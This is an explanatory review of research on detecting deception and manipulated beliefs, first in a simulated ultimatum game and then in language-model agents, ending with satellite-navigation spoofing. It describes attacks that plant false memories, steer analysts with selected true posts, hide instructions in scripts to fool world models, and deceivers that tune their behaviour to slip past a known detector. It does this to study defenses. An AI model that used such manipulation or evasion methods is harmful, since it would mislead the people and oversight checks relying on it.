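*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game in which threshold senders almost always open with an offer of zero, while a deceptive sender opens with 0.1 to 0.4. Under the paper's settings, a random sender is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times as likely as a threshold sender to open with 0.4. Each later offer can shift the odds back by a factor of at most 11, because a random sender makes every offer with probability 1/11. The remaining 11 offers can together shift the odds back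 by a factor of at most 3 × 10¹¹, so an opening offer of 0.4 is enough to keep the receiver believing that the sender is random for the whole game.

In the 2026 version, threshold senders are less predictable, and an opening offer of 0.5 favors the random type by at most about 20 to 1. A few low offers should be able to reverse that, unless the deceiver also raises an offer just after an acceptance, which a threshold sender never does. A deceiver can gain more from a single offer that ordinary players would be unlikely to make when those players are more predictable.

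### Testing whether any familiar type fits

Bayes' rule compares the types on the receiver's list with one another, so one of them always ends up with the highest probability, even if all of them describe the sender badly. Alon and colleagues therefore added a detector that checks each type separately. The receiver still cannot work out what the sender is doing, but it can notice that the sender's behavior fits none of the types on its list.

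One check uses the typical set, an idea from information theory. A sequence belongs to a type's typical set if every action occurs about as often as that type would produce it:

|observed frequency − predicted frequency| ≤ δ × predicted frequency

Here δ sets the tolerance. Twelve offers of 0.1 fail this test for a random sender, because 0.1 appears 100% of the time instead of the expected 9%. In a short game, however, honest senders also fail. With δ at 0.3, each of the 11 possible offers would have to appear exactly once in 12 rounds, which is impossible. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change with the length of the game.

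The frequency test also assumes that each action is independent of earlier ones, but a threshold sender's offers depend on the receiver's replies. For such senders, Alon and colleagues use a test based on compression. For each type, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers that the type might have made so far. It compresses each of these, and the real sequence, with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The type passes if the real sequence's compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios, so δ = 0.1 accepts the middle 80%.

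Compression measures how repetitive offers are and is a poor measure of how generous they are. A varied sequence of offers between 0.1 and 0.3 may compress about as well as one between 0.7 and 0.9. The detector therefore also simulates the total reward the receiver should have earned so far from each type. A type passes this test if the real total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. An unusually high total also fails, although a designer could remove the upper limit.

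The rule for combining the tests is

fₜ = fₜ₋₁ AND compression test AND reward test

where fₜ records whether a type is still possible after round t. A type that fails either test in any round is ruled out for the rest of the game, and the alarm sounds when no type is left. This prevents a deceiver from passing as a random sender early on and as a threshold sender later, if its early offers have already ruled out the threshold types.

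The same strictness produces false alarms. With ω at 0.3, the reward test accepts only the middle 40% of simulated totals, so a genuine random sender will fail it about 60% of the time in each round, and the sender faces the test repeatedly.

### Responding without a model of the opponent

After an alarm, the agent stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a fixed policy. In games where both players can gain, Alon and colleagues use a grim trigger, in which the receiver rejects every remaining offer, so neither player earns anything more.

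In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent instead uses minimax, picking the action with the least bad worst case. Alon and colleagues tested this in a second game, also of 12 rounds. One of two payoff tables is selected at random, and each entry is the amount the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
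| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The column player does not know which table applies, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end. Suppose table 1 applies and the row player knows this. A simple row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it expects 2 from the top row and 0.67 from the bottom, and plays top. A column player of depth 0 infers from this that table 1 applies, picks middle and loses nothing.

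A row player of depth 1 opens with the bottom row instead. The column player infers table 2, picks left and loses 4. In the simulations, the gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points per round, out of a possible 8.

A column player of depth 2 recognizes the bluff. It picks the right-hand column while the row player is on the bottom row, and wins 2. The row player is now the victim because it cannot model an opponent this deep. The frequency test can still show that the column player is behaving unlike a player of depth 0, but the reward test doesn't help because the payoffs are hidden. Once the row player detects the anomaly, it switches to its minimax choice, the top row, where the worst outcome is 0 instead of −2. The column player then does best by playing honestly and picking the middle column, and both get 0.

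### Effects on earnings

Alon and colleagues tried five values of δ with each of five values of ω to see how the settings affect the ultimatum game. They report 50 runs of each combination, although the caption to their main results gives 20. In their algorithm, higher values of both parameters are stricter, but they sometimes describe a small ω as strict. The table gives the receiver's average reward per round.

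| Sender | No detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at low settings, and much less at high ones |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Up to about 0.2, at low settings |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1, unless δ and ω are both 0.1 |

The detector made the split more equal. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, it cut the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But this ratio can fall even when the receiver earns less, as happened in most settings against the deceiver with the higher threshold.

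False alarms were the main drawback. Even with both parameters at 0.1, the chance of wrongly rejecting a random sender rose to just under 50%, and at high settings it came close to 100%. The compression test caused more of these errors in early rounds, and the reward test caused more in later ones.

At low settings, the detector lowers the receiver's reward by about 0.1 per round against a random sender and raises it by about 0.1 against a deceiver with threshold 0.1. If the receiver could meet only these two kinds of sender, the detector would raise its average reward only if more than roughly half of them were deceivers. A receiver that also values fairness, or wants to discourage future deceivers, might use the detector even if deceivers were less common.

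### A deceiver who knows the detector

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the detector works. The deceiver simulates the tests before each offer, varies its offers so that they don't compress too well, and adds enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total within the normal range. Alon and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The deceiver stays hidden by learning a new trick in response to the detector, but it earns less with the new trick than with the old one.

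The reward test limits how much a deceiver can withhold. If the receiver accepts every offer, a random sender gives it 6 units over 12 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. With ω at 0.1, the test tolerates totals down to about 4.6. A deceiver that stays just above this limit can withhold 1.4 units, or about 0.12 per round, compared with 0.4 per round from a receiver with no detector. Over 100 rounds, it could withhold about 4 units, or 0.04 per round. The tolerated shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the receiver can lose less per round in a longer relationship.

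The receivers in the simulations earned less than this calculation suggests, partly because deceivers still set off the alarm, and when the receivers then refused, both players got nothing.

The reward test works here because the receiver sees its own earnings. A deceiver that imitated a random sender perfectly would give away half the money on average and do the receiver no harm. By contrast, the illusory attacks described earlier could be undetectable and damaging because their victims never learned their true reward.

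### When refusal is a credible threat

A receiver that refuses an offer of 0.1 gives up 0.1. If it reconsidered its options in every round, it would therefore accept, and a sender that foresaw this would ignore any threat to refuse. The threat is credible in the simulations because refusal is built into the receiver's program and the deceiver knows it.

Whether the threat changes the deceiver's behavior depends on how much the deceiver stands to lose. To pass as a random sender, it has to offer close to 0.5 on average. A deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 still gains about 0.4 per round this way, so it keeps up the pretense as long as it benefits. A deceiver with a threshold of 0.5 gains almost nothing, so it has little reason to pretend and soon sets off the alarm. Alon and colleagues describe this as deterrence, because a sender that gains nothing by following the receiver's rules prefers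 not to play.

Refusal would be a poor deterrent outside these conditions. A deceiver that does not know about the detector cannot take it into account, and one that can return under a new name may not mind being shut out. An attacker that wants to stop the agent from working could trigger a permanent refusal on purpose.

An alarm also shows only that the sender doesn't match any type on the receiver's list. The sender might be more generous than expected, or an ordinary player whom the designer described inaccurately. The simulations avoid the second problem by giving the receiver an exact description of every simple sender. Real agents will rarely have one, so Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no output with a score for how well the behavior fits the listed types, which would allow a milder response to weak evidence. They also mention that, if the players can communicate,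 the receiver could give a warning shot instead of retaliating endlessly.

### Excessive suspicion

An agent could avoid the need for such a detector by reasoning more deeply. In the 2024 study, a receiver of depth 2 knew that a deceiver might pretend to be random. It responded by pretending to have higher demands, which led some deceivers to make better offers.

The extra depth hurt the receiver when the sender was simple. The receiver of depth 2 needed 5 rounds on average to recognize a truly random sender, compared with 2 rounds for a receiver of depth 0. It did worse against threshold senders, which it no longer considered possible. Their low opening offers did not look like a deceiver's, so the receiver took them for random senders and accepted most of their offers. If it had refused a few times, the senders would have raised their offers and exposed the mistake, but it saw no reason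 to refuse and so never encountered evidence against its belief.

Alon and colleagues compare this with paranoia, in which people see hidden intentions in innocent behavior. If a friend does not return your wave, the simplest explanation is that the friend did not see you. Someone who reasons too deeply may decide that the friend ignored them on purpose, or even followed them there to do it.

The 2026 paper proposes another way the same kind of suspicion could arise. A person with an oversensitive anomaly detector might treat an ordinary mismatch as a sign of malice without any elaborate theory about what the other person is thinking. Alon and colleagues note that psychiatrists have long suspected that faulty anomaly detection contributes to delusions.

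Both accounts rest on simulations, and neither paper tests them on patients. But they make different predictions that an experiment could check. In the ultimatum game, a player with an oversensitive detector breaks off contact with a harmless partner, while a player that reasons too deeply keeps accepting poor offers from a simple partner.

### Related work and extensions

The detector is the latest work in a line of research on how deception and suspicion develop together. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), simulated buyers hid their preferences from sellers by making their actions less informative, and suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore those actions. Nitay Alon, the lead researcher on the detector, described it in AIhub's interview *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026) as a middle ground between reasoning too little about others, which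 leaves an agent open to deception, and reasoning too much, which leads to paranoia. Alon plans to study how people learn when to reason about other minds and when to rely on a simpler routine. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats choosing how deeply to reason as a separate step that comes before any reasoning about another person's beliefs.

*AVCORP* (2026), which deals with deception in conversation, argues instead that a detector has to reason about what the speaker wants it to believe, and why, because a deceiver works one level above its target. The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different situations. Alon and colleagues' receiver gets a number after every round and can notice a shortfall without understanding its cause, while someone listening to a plausible story may have no such number to check until after acting on it.

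No one appears to have independently replicated the detector's results yet, and Alon and colleagues leave tests against deceivers that reason more deeply in the ultimatum game to future work. They suggest using a similar detector to check whether a language model's output is what one would expect in a given context. That would be much harder than in the ultimatum game, where the receiver had to consider only three types of sender and 11 possible offers. It is also hard to tell how deeply a language model reasons about others. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) warns that test questions with many layers of belief can have shortcuts, so a model may answer them correctly without reasoning at that depth.

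## Experiments on agents built from language models

The receiver in the ultimatum game had exact descriptions of three kinds of sender. An agent built from a language model has no such descriptions, keeps no list of hypotheses, and reports no variance, so we must find a way to measure its beliefs before we can tell whether an attacker has changed them.

### Measuring a model's beliefs

Researchers can ask a model to state a probability, or they can record the probability it assigns to each possible answer before it picks one. They can also examine its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. They often interpret these by training a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations.

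These measurements agree only in part. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared output probabilities with activations in an assistant that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. They measured three versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, against an ideal Bayesian assistant.

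| Version of the model | Recommendations that matched the ideal assistant's | Matches when a probe read the choice from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 33% (chance) | 37% |
| Trained on users' true choices | 69% | 71% |
| Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations | 84% | 87% |

The probes recovered the models' choices well. They also recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from the two trained versions, most clearly in the middle layers. A model made better choices when its decoded choice was closer to the ideal, but not noticeably better ones when its decoded belief was closer. When Tsvilodub and colleagues copied the belief activations of the best version into the version trained on users' choices, its recommendations improved somewhat, so the beliefs do have some effect. Still, an operator who monitors only decoded beliefs could see a sound belief just before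 a bad action.

A model's statements can also differ from its actions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed 55% of its stated positions and 41% of its actions in related tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 25% of its stated positions but 40% of its actions, so an operator who only asked for its views would probably have underestimated the change in its behavior.

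He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second language model read the first model's reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They did not use stated or output probabilities because they consider both poorly calibrated. The second model's ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people. The ratings measure how the text comes across to a reader, which may not be what drives the agent's next action.

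### Tests of Bayesian updating

Whether language models update according to Bayes' rule depends heavily on the model and on how it works through the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. A model that gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance should be willing to pay 1.10 for two bets that together always return 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

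Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in the game of 20 questions and in an invented world of proteins, which had made-up names and random properties so that models could not rely on memory. They gave each model a prior, let it choose experiments, and measured the KL divergence between the ideal posterior and the model's own. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models calculated exact posteriors where a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also came close to the ideal posterior on problems with no exact formula.

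This removes one weakness, but attackers often exploit another. In the protein world, a model can calculate the probability of each result under each hypothesis, but it usually cannot do this for a web page whose author may have chosen what to leave out. The judge also calculated correctly, but she convicted the wrong people because she did not know about the prosecutor's secret repeats.

Models that answer without such calculations can give up too much of what they already know. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes how nine models changed their answers to arithmetic questions after someone proposed an answer. In the notation of *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the new probability p of an answer y depends on the old probability q:

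log p(y) = w × log q(y) + tilt(y) + constant

The tilt is zero for every answer except the proposed one, and w is the weight of the prior. Bayes' rule gives w = 1, but in all nine models w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model assigns one answer nine times the probability of another, and then receives a proposal for a third answer that has no bearing on those two. The odds between the first two should stay at 9 to 1, but with these weights they fall to somewhere between 1.6 to 1 and 4.2 to 1. The weight was also lower when the proposal came from a tool than when the same value came from a user. An attacker who controls a tool may therefore weaken a model's prior more than one who can only talk to the model.

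*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters over several turns of evidence. Larger models inferred hidden quantities more accurately and sometimes matched the Bayesian posterior, but their forecasts did not reliably improve. In simulated trials with a prosecution and a defense, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found only moderate correlations between large models' stated posteriors and Bayesian ones. The models still deviated from Bayesian posteriors even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule.

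### The Martingale Score

As the prosecutor example showed, a correct Bayesian's posteriors average to its prior, so it cannot predict the direction of its own next update. He and colleagues turned this principle, the martingale property, into a test that, like the belief-movement test, does not need to know the right answer. They fit the line

Δb = M × b + c

where b is the belief before a step of reasoning, Δb is the change during that step, and c is a constant. The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, and a positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

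Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, forecast events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. A score of 0.10 means that a belief of 80% rises by 5 percentage points more per step, on average, than a belief of 30%.

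Asking models to think critically barely lowered the average score across all the tests, from 0.075 to 0.072. Having two copies of a model debate was more promising for forecasts, where none of the scores differed significantly from zero. Entrenchment was also associated with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that it reflects a real fault in reasoning.

The judge's errors may hide some of the effect. If the judge happens to rate the first belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, which lowers M. Each score also summarizes more than 100 questions, so it can't show whether someone has manipulated one particular belief. The study by He and colleagues examined the models' own reasoning, not their response to new outside evidence. If planted beliefs behave the same way, an agent that thinks longer about a false belief may become more committed to it.

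### Ordinary drift

A detector for belief changes has to tolerate those that occur without an attacker. Geng and colleagues measured these by asking models the same questions before and after ordinary work. In one test, the models read up to 80,000 words on political and historical subjects. In another, they searched for material themselves and wrote a report. The table shows how often their positions on 51 political questions changed.

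| Model | Stated, after reading | Stated, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

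Some of these changes may be random variation between answers, and others may be reasonable responses to a good argument. A detector that flags every reversal would flag both kinds. If an attacker reached one reading session in 100 and always reversed GPT-5's position on a question, while ordinary reversals occurred in 13.5% of the other sessions, only about 1 alarm in 14 would come from the attack.

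The normal rate of change also depends on how much the model has read and how long the conversation has run. With two conservative books, Geng and colleagues found that changes generally increased as the excerpt grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (pieces of words). With two progressive books, most changes came early, if they came at all. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. An operator would need to set separate alarm limits for different tasks and lengths, and keep checking actions after stated views had settled.

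### Steering with selected truths

The island agent mistakenly treated a digest of true notices as a complete record. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make a similar mistake. Their attacker controls several social media accounts and tries to get an analyst agent to accept a rumor, but may post only true statements. A team of language models selects, writes and orders the posts, and checks whether a simulated reader would infer the rumor. The analyst then reads the posts in a public feed and answers a question about what happened.

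The rumors came from six news events of 2014 and 2015, including the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and the Germanwings crash. Five separate analysts judged each rumor. The attack succeeded 74% of the time on average against proprietary models and 71% against open ones, but success rates varied widely among the 14 models.

| Analyst's model | Analysts who accepted the rumor |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% |
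| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size | 79.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable. Their results for open models support this, and asking two of those models to reason step by step raised the attack's success rate by another 3 to 5 percentage points. Among proprietary models, however, the attack succeeded less often against newer and larger ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise because the open reasoning models are good at constructing causal stories but have fewer safeguards.

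In the *Charlie Hebdo* case, the full coordinated team succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 27% for a single model doing all the work. Leaving out the step that arranges the posts lowered the team's success rate by only 7 percentage points, so most of the team's advantage did not depend on the order of the posts. The attack worked best with 11 to 15 posts. With fewer, the analyst had too little material for a story, and with more, contradictions began to appear.

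It is harder to say how many false beliefs the attack caused. The main experiments have no control group reading a feed without an attacker, so some analysts might have accepted the rumor anyway. Some of the rumors were unverified and not necessarily false. The attacking team itself checked that each post was true, so it could have missed a misleading paraphrase.

Hu and colleagues then passed the analysts' reports to a second stage, where either a majority vote or another language model, which could also see the original posts, decided whether to accept the conclusion. Both methods accepted the rumor more than 60% of the time overall, although the judging model did slightly better than the vote. A confident report from an honest analyst can therefore give a rumor more credibility than the posts it came from.

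### Planted memories and identity beliefs

An attacker who can write to an agent's stored profile or memory can plant a false belief directly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, studied what happens when someone changes an agent's belief about whether it is dealing with people. They assigned 64 GPT-4o mini agents to groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. Column 7 split the points about equally, and lower columns favored the agent's own group.

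The agents favored their own group when the other group consisted of agents, but not when the researchers told them it consisted of humans. The attacker then tried to suppress this restraint by stating in each agent's profile that no real humans were taking part. In a second version, the attacker inserted short remarks to the same effect into the notes agents wrote after each trial. The table gives the average column chosen when one recipient came from each group.

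| Condition | Favoritism costs the other group twice the gain | The same as the gain | Half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other group described as agents | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Other group described as humans | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Humans, with false profile | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Humans, with false memories | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Humans, with both | 6.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Humans, with both attacks and a memory gate | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

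In the middle column of results, the false memories shifted the typical choice from 12 points each to about 16 for the agent's own group and 8 for the other. Their effect also lasted longer than that of the false profile, whose influence faded over repeated trials. The attacker had refined the remarks by measuring how much each one lowered the agent's stated probability that a human was present. Unrefined remarks produced a weaker version of the same bias.

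No humans took part in the experiment, so the planted statement was true. The results show that a stored statement about identity can change an agent's behavior, but not that an agent would keep believing it when a real person supplied contrary evidence. The profile also told agents to treat every counterpart as system-generated, so some of its effect may come from agents following that instruction. The study measured average choices, so its results are not comparable with the success rates for the rumors.

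The memory gate in the last row scans text before the agent stores it and replaces unverified claims about who is human with a note that the agent cannot tell. This returned the agents' choices to normal. However, Wang and colleagues tested the gate only against the attack it was built to stop, not against attackers who rephrase the claim to get past it. They also did not measure how often it rewrites harmless notes.

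### Steering a world model

Attackers can also target an agent's generative model. Some agents have a world model, a separate model that predicts what an action will do before the agent carries it out. If an attacker can make this model predict that a harmful action will be harmless, the agent may approve the action.

In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on computer scripts. They wrote 100 scripts for each of seven possible weaknesses, using a free language model to imitate an attacker with few resources. They ran every script in an isolated environment and checked whether the world model had predicted its exact output.

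| Source of difficulty | Qwen-AgentWorld correct | Code World Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the outside environment | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
| Chance or timing | 31% | 9% |
| Software changes | 41% | 9% |
| Long computation | 48% | 31% |
| Misleading names or structure | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions hidden in the script | 96% | 55% |

The study's headline figure, that attackers can cause wrong predictions up to 95% of the time, comes from the 5% in the first row. It includes every mismatch, even a harmless wrong guess about a network connection, whereas an attacker usually needs a particular wrong prediction. Imgrund and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on an agent, and they knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model.

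Both models were much less accurate on scripts that failed, which could help an attacker. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct exit code, which shows whether a script succeeded, for 97% of scripts that finished normally but only 49% of those that ran out of time or memory. For the Code World Model, the figures were 88% and 1%. Both models also underestimated running times in 95% of cases, sometimes predicting less than a second for a script that ran for tens of minutes. An agent that trusted these predictions could approve a script that ties up its machine.

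A better model could avoid some of these errors, such as being misled by a function's name, but it still could not know the state of a network it has never observed or which of several simultaneous processes will finish first. For these cases, Imgrund and colleagues recommend that the agent look up the missing facts itself and limit the time and memory any script can use.

### Activations, memories and disagreement

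One proposed way to detect manipulation is to compare a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites RevPRAG, a 2025 detector that looks for signs of poisoned documents in activations. The flight experiment suggests that such a detector should monitor activations that encode the model's choice as well as those that encode its beliefs. That experiment had no attacker, so it gives no detection or false alarm rate.

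Honest documents change a model's activations, as poisoned ones do. If researchers test a detector only on poisoned documents that reverse the model's answer and honest ones that confirm it, the detector may do well just by recognizing that the answer changed. It would then raise false alarms whenever an honest document changed the model's answer. A fair test needs honest documents that correct a mistaken belief, and an attacker who tries to change the model's choice while keeping the monitored activations close to normal.

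Another approach is to check an agent's stored memories for contradictions. A single false note that the northern meter reads low might conflict with a year of maintenance notes. But the attacker in the identity experiment added a remark to every new note, so the false memories supported one another. Checking for contradictions would have revealed little wrong with them without also comparing the memories with a trusted record that the attacker could not edit.

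Operators could also compare several models that read the same material. Hu and colleagues suggest that unusually strong agreement might reveal a coordinated campaign, but they did not test this. Clear and honest evidence also produces strong agreement, so the detector would need an estimate of how much disagreement to expect.

Taking a majority vote among analysts can make a rumor more likely to be accepted. If each of five analysts independently accepts a rumor 74% of the time, a majority will accept it 89% of the time. If each accepts it 42% of the time, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did, a majority will accept it about 36% of the time. In practice, analysts that read the same posts will tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting even when each one is usually right.

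Comparing repeated predictions from a single model has the same weakness, because the predictions could agree on a wrong answer. Imgrund and colleagues recommend this comparison for finding scripts whose results depend on chance, but did not test it. In several of their examples, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted that simultaneous processes would finish in the order the script listed them, and it could repeat that error in each prediction.

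Any of these detectors could do better in a first test than against an attacker trying to evade it. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhan and colleagues, who found that adaptive attackers could break published defenses against instructions hidden in outside material.

### Provenance and copied sources

Suppose three web pages report that a supplier has closed, and each report is four times as likely if the supplier has closed as if it has not. An agent that starts with even odds and treats the pages as independent multiplies the odds by 64 and becomes 98% sure. If all three pages copied one press release, the agent has one piece of evidence and should be 80% sure. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns of the same double counting in forecasting agents.

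Independent reports differ from copies in their provenance, the record of where each claim came from and how it reached the agent. The size of a belief update does not reveal whether the agent has mistaken one for the other, because three independent reports and three copies of one press release may contain the same words and move the agent's belief by the same amount. A planted report can also move it as far as a true one. If the agent can trace all three copies to the press release, it can count them once, though they might still add a little evidence if each editor checked the story before publishing it.

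Provenance can't establish that the original source was honest. Someone at the supplier could issue a false press release, and the agent would correctly trace it to the supplier.

### Auditable belief updates

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed an agent that considers the provenance of evidence when updating its beliefs. The agent records each belief along with its strength, uncertainty, supporting evidence, the reliability of the sources, and a score for how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. When new information arrives, a language model proposes a change. The system then traces the evidence to its original sources and treats pieces of evidence with a common origin as dependent.

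A gate decides what happens next. It accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it, and records the reasons. A change needs traceable evidence above a minimum quality, and its size cannot exceed

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty of the belief, and r measures signs of pressure, such as urgency or unsupported repetition. These three range from 0 to 1, and η sets the overall scale. The table applies the formula to some invented values, with η at 1.

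| Situation | Q | u | r | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence about a settled belief | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Weak evidence, presented with pressure | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Good evidence about an uncertain belief | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

The last row shows a drawback of this formula, which allows less movement when the prediction is uncertain. A Kalman filter moves further in that case, because new evidence should count for more when the prediction is less reliable. The formula may protect an undecided agent but slow it down when good evidence would help most.

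A limit on each change can't stop slow drift, so the gate also keeps a history and compares the total change with all the evidence gathered so far.

Li and colleagues tested several parts of this design. One test used 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images, and counted unsafe responses instead of false beliefs. Without protection, 68% of responses were unsafe. The gate reduced this to 8.2% and blocked 2.5% of 1,013 harmless cases. When the researchers tuned it to block at most 1% of harmless cases, it stopped none of the unsafe responses. With a 5% limit, it let unsafe responses through in 6.7% of the deceptive cases and blocked 3.0% of harmless cases not used for tuning.

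In another test, 400 cases tempted an agent to use a malicious tool. Without protection, the agent chose the tool in 6.5% of cases. The gate stopped every attempt, but so did a simple list of approved tools. Simulations of two further scenarios also favored the gate, but Li and colleagues had built the scenarios' behavior into the simulations, so these results illustrate the idea without testing it on real agents.

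The most informative test lasted four rounds. The attacks used several apparent sources that shared one origin, a trusted source that gradually changed its claims, or small updates that built up a belief that went beyond the evidence. An agent running GPT-4o mini decided whether to authorize each update before the defense checked it.

| Defense | Unsafe updates stored, out of 240 attacks | Honest updates blocked, out of 219 |
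|---|---|---|
| None | 74 (31%) | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 (10%) | 0 |
| Classifier trained on provenance | 20 (8%) | 10 (5%) |
| Gate without shared-origin and history checks | 74 (31%) | 0 |
| Full gate | 0 | 0 |

All 20 of the classifier's failures involved a trusted source that changed its claims gradually. The full gate had no failures in 240 attacks, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%.

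Li and colleagues matched the attacks and honest updates on the apparent strength of their evidence and the declared reliability of their sources. Without the checks that trace shared origins and keep a history, the gate therefore had little basis for distinguishing attacks from honest updates and performed no better than no defense. The test supports using these two checks, but it can't show how much each contributed because they were removed together. It provides little evidence for the formula that limits each change.

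Li and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the gate, and they leave forged provenance, corrupted source registries and attacks on the belief record itself to future work. Three of them also worked on *Lying with Truths*, but they did not test the gate against that attack. It would be difficult to stop because each post is true and comes from an apparently separate account. The gate would have to detect that the accounts share an operator, which a platform may be able to do when the agent cannot.

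## Evidence from deployed systems

Records from deployed systems show what happens outside the laboratory, but usually only after somebody has noticed a problem. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers know when each attack begins and can count the ones a detector misses. The best deployment records concern satellite navigation, because airlines, pilots and researchers have collected years of data on false positions.

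### Satellite fixes and inertial sensors

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals. GPS is the American system, and the general term GNSS (global navigation satellite system) also covers the Russian, Chinese and European ones. The signals are weak, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to make the receiver calculate a false position (spoofing).

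Many vehicles and phones also have inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known position, a filter adds up these measurements to predict the current position. A spoofer cannot alter the sensors by radio, but their small errors accumulate, so the filter uses satellite fixes to correct its prediction. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026), a paper on drones, treats the innovation (the gap between a fix and the prediction) as the sum of the filter's existing error, the receiver's ordinary noise and the spoofer's offset. A false fix raises no alarm if this sum stays within the alarm limit.

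A spoofer might try to move a stationary phone's apparent position by 150 meters. If the position shifts that far in one second, the phone's inertial sensors should have measured an acceleration of about 300 m/s², or 30 times gravity. They measured no such acceleration, so the filter can reject the fix. If the position instead drifts that far over 10 minutes at a steadily increasing speed, the acceleration is only about 0.0008 m/s², far below the ordinary error of a phone's sensors. The filter may then attribute the difference to sensor error and adjust a correct prediction toward the false position, much as the water-level filter followed the slow drift.

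Jamming the receiver first can make a sudden jump easier to hide from this test, although the loss of signal is itself a warning. Without fixes, the filter's position estimate becomes less certain. If the standard deviation of its prediction grows from 5 to 50 meters, and that of a fix is 5 meters, a limit of 2 standard deviations of their difference widens from about 14 meters to 100.

### Field trials

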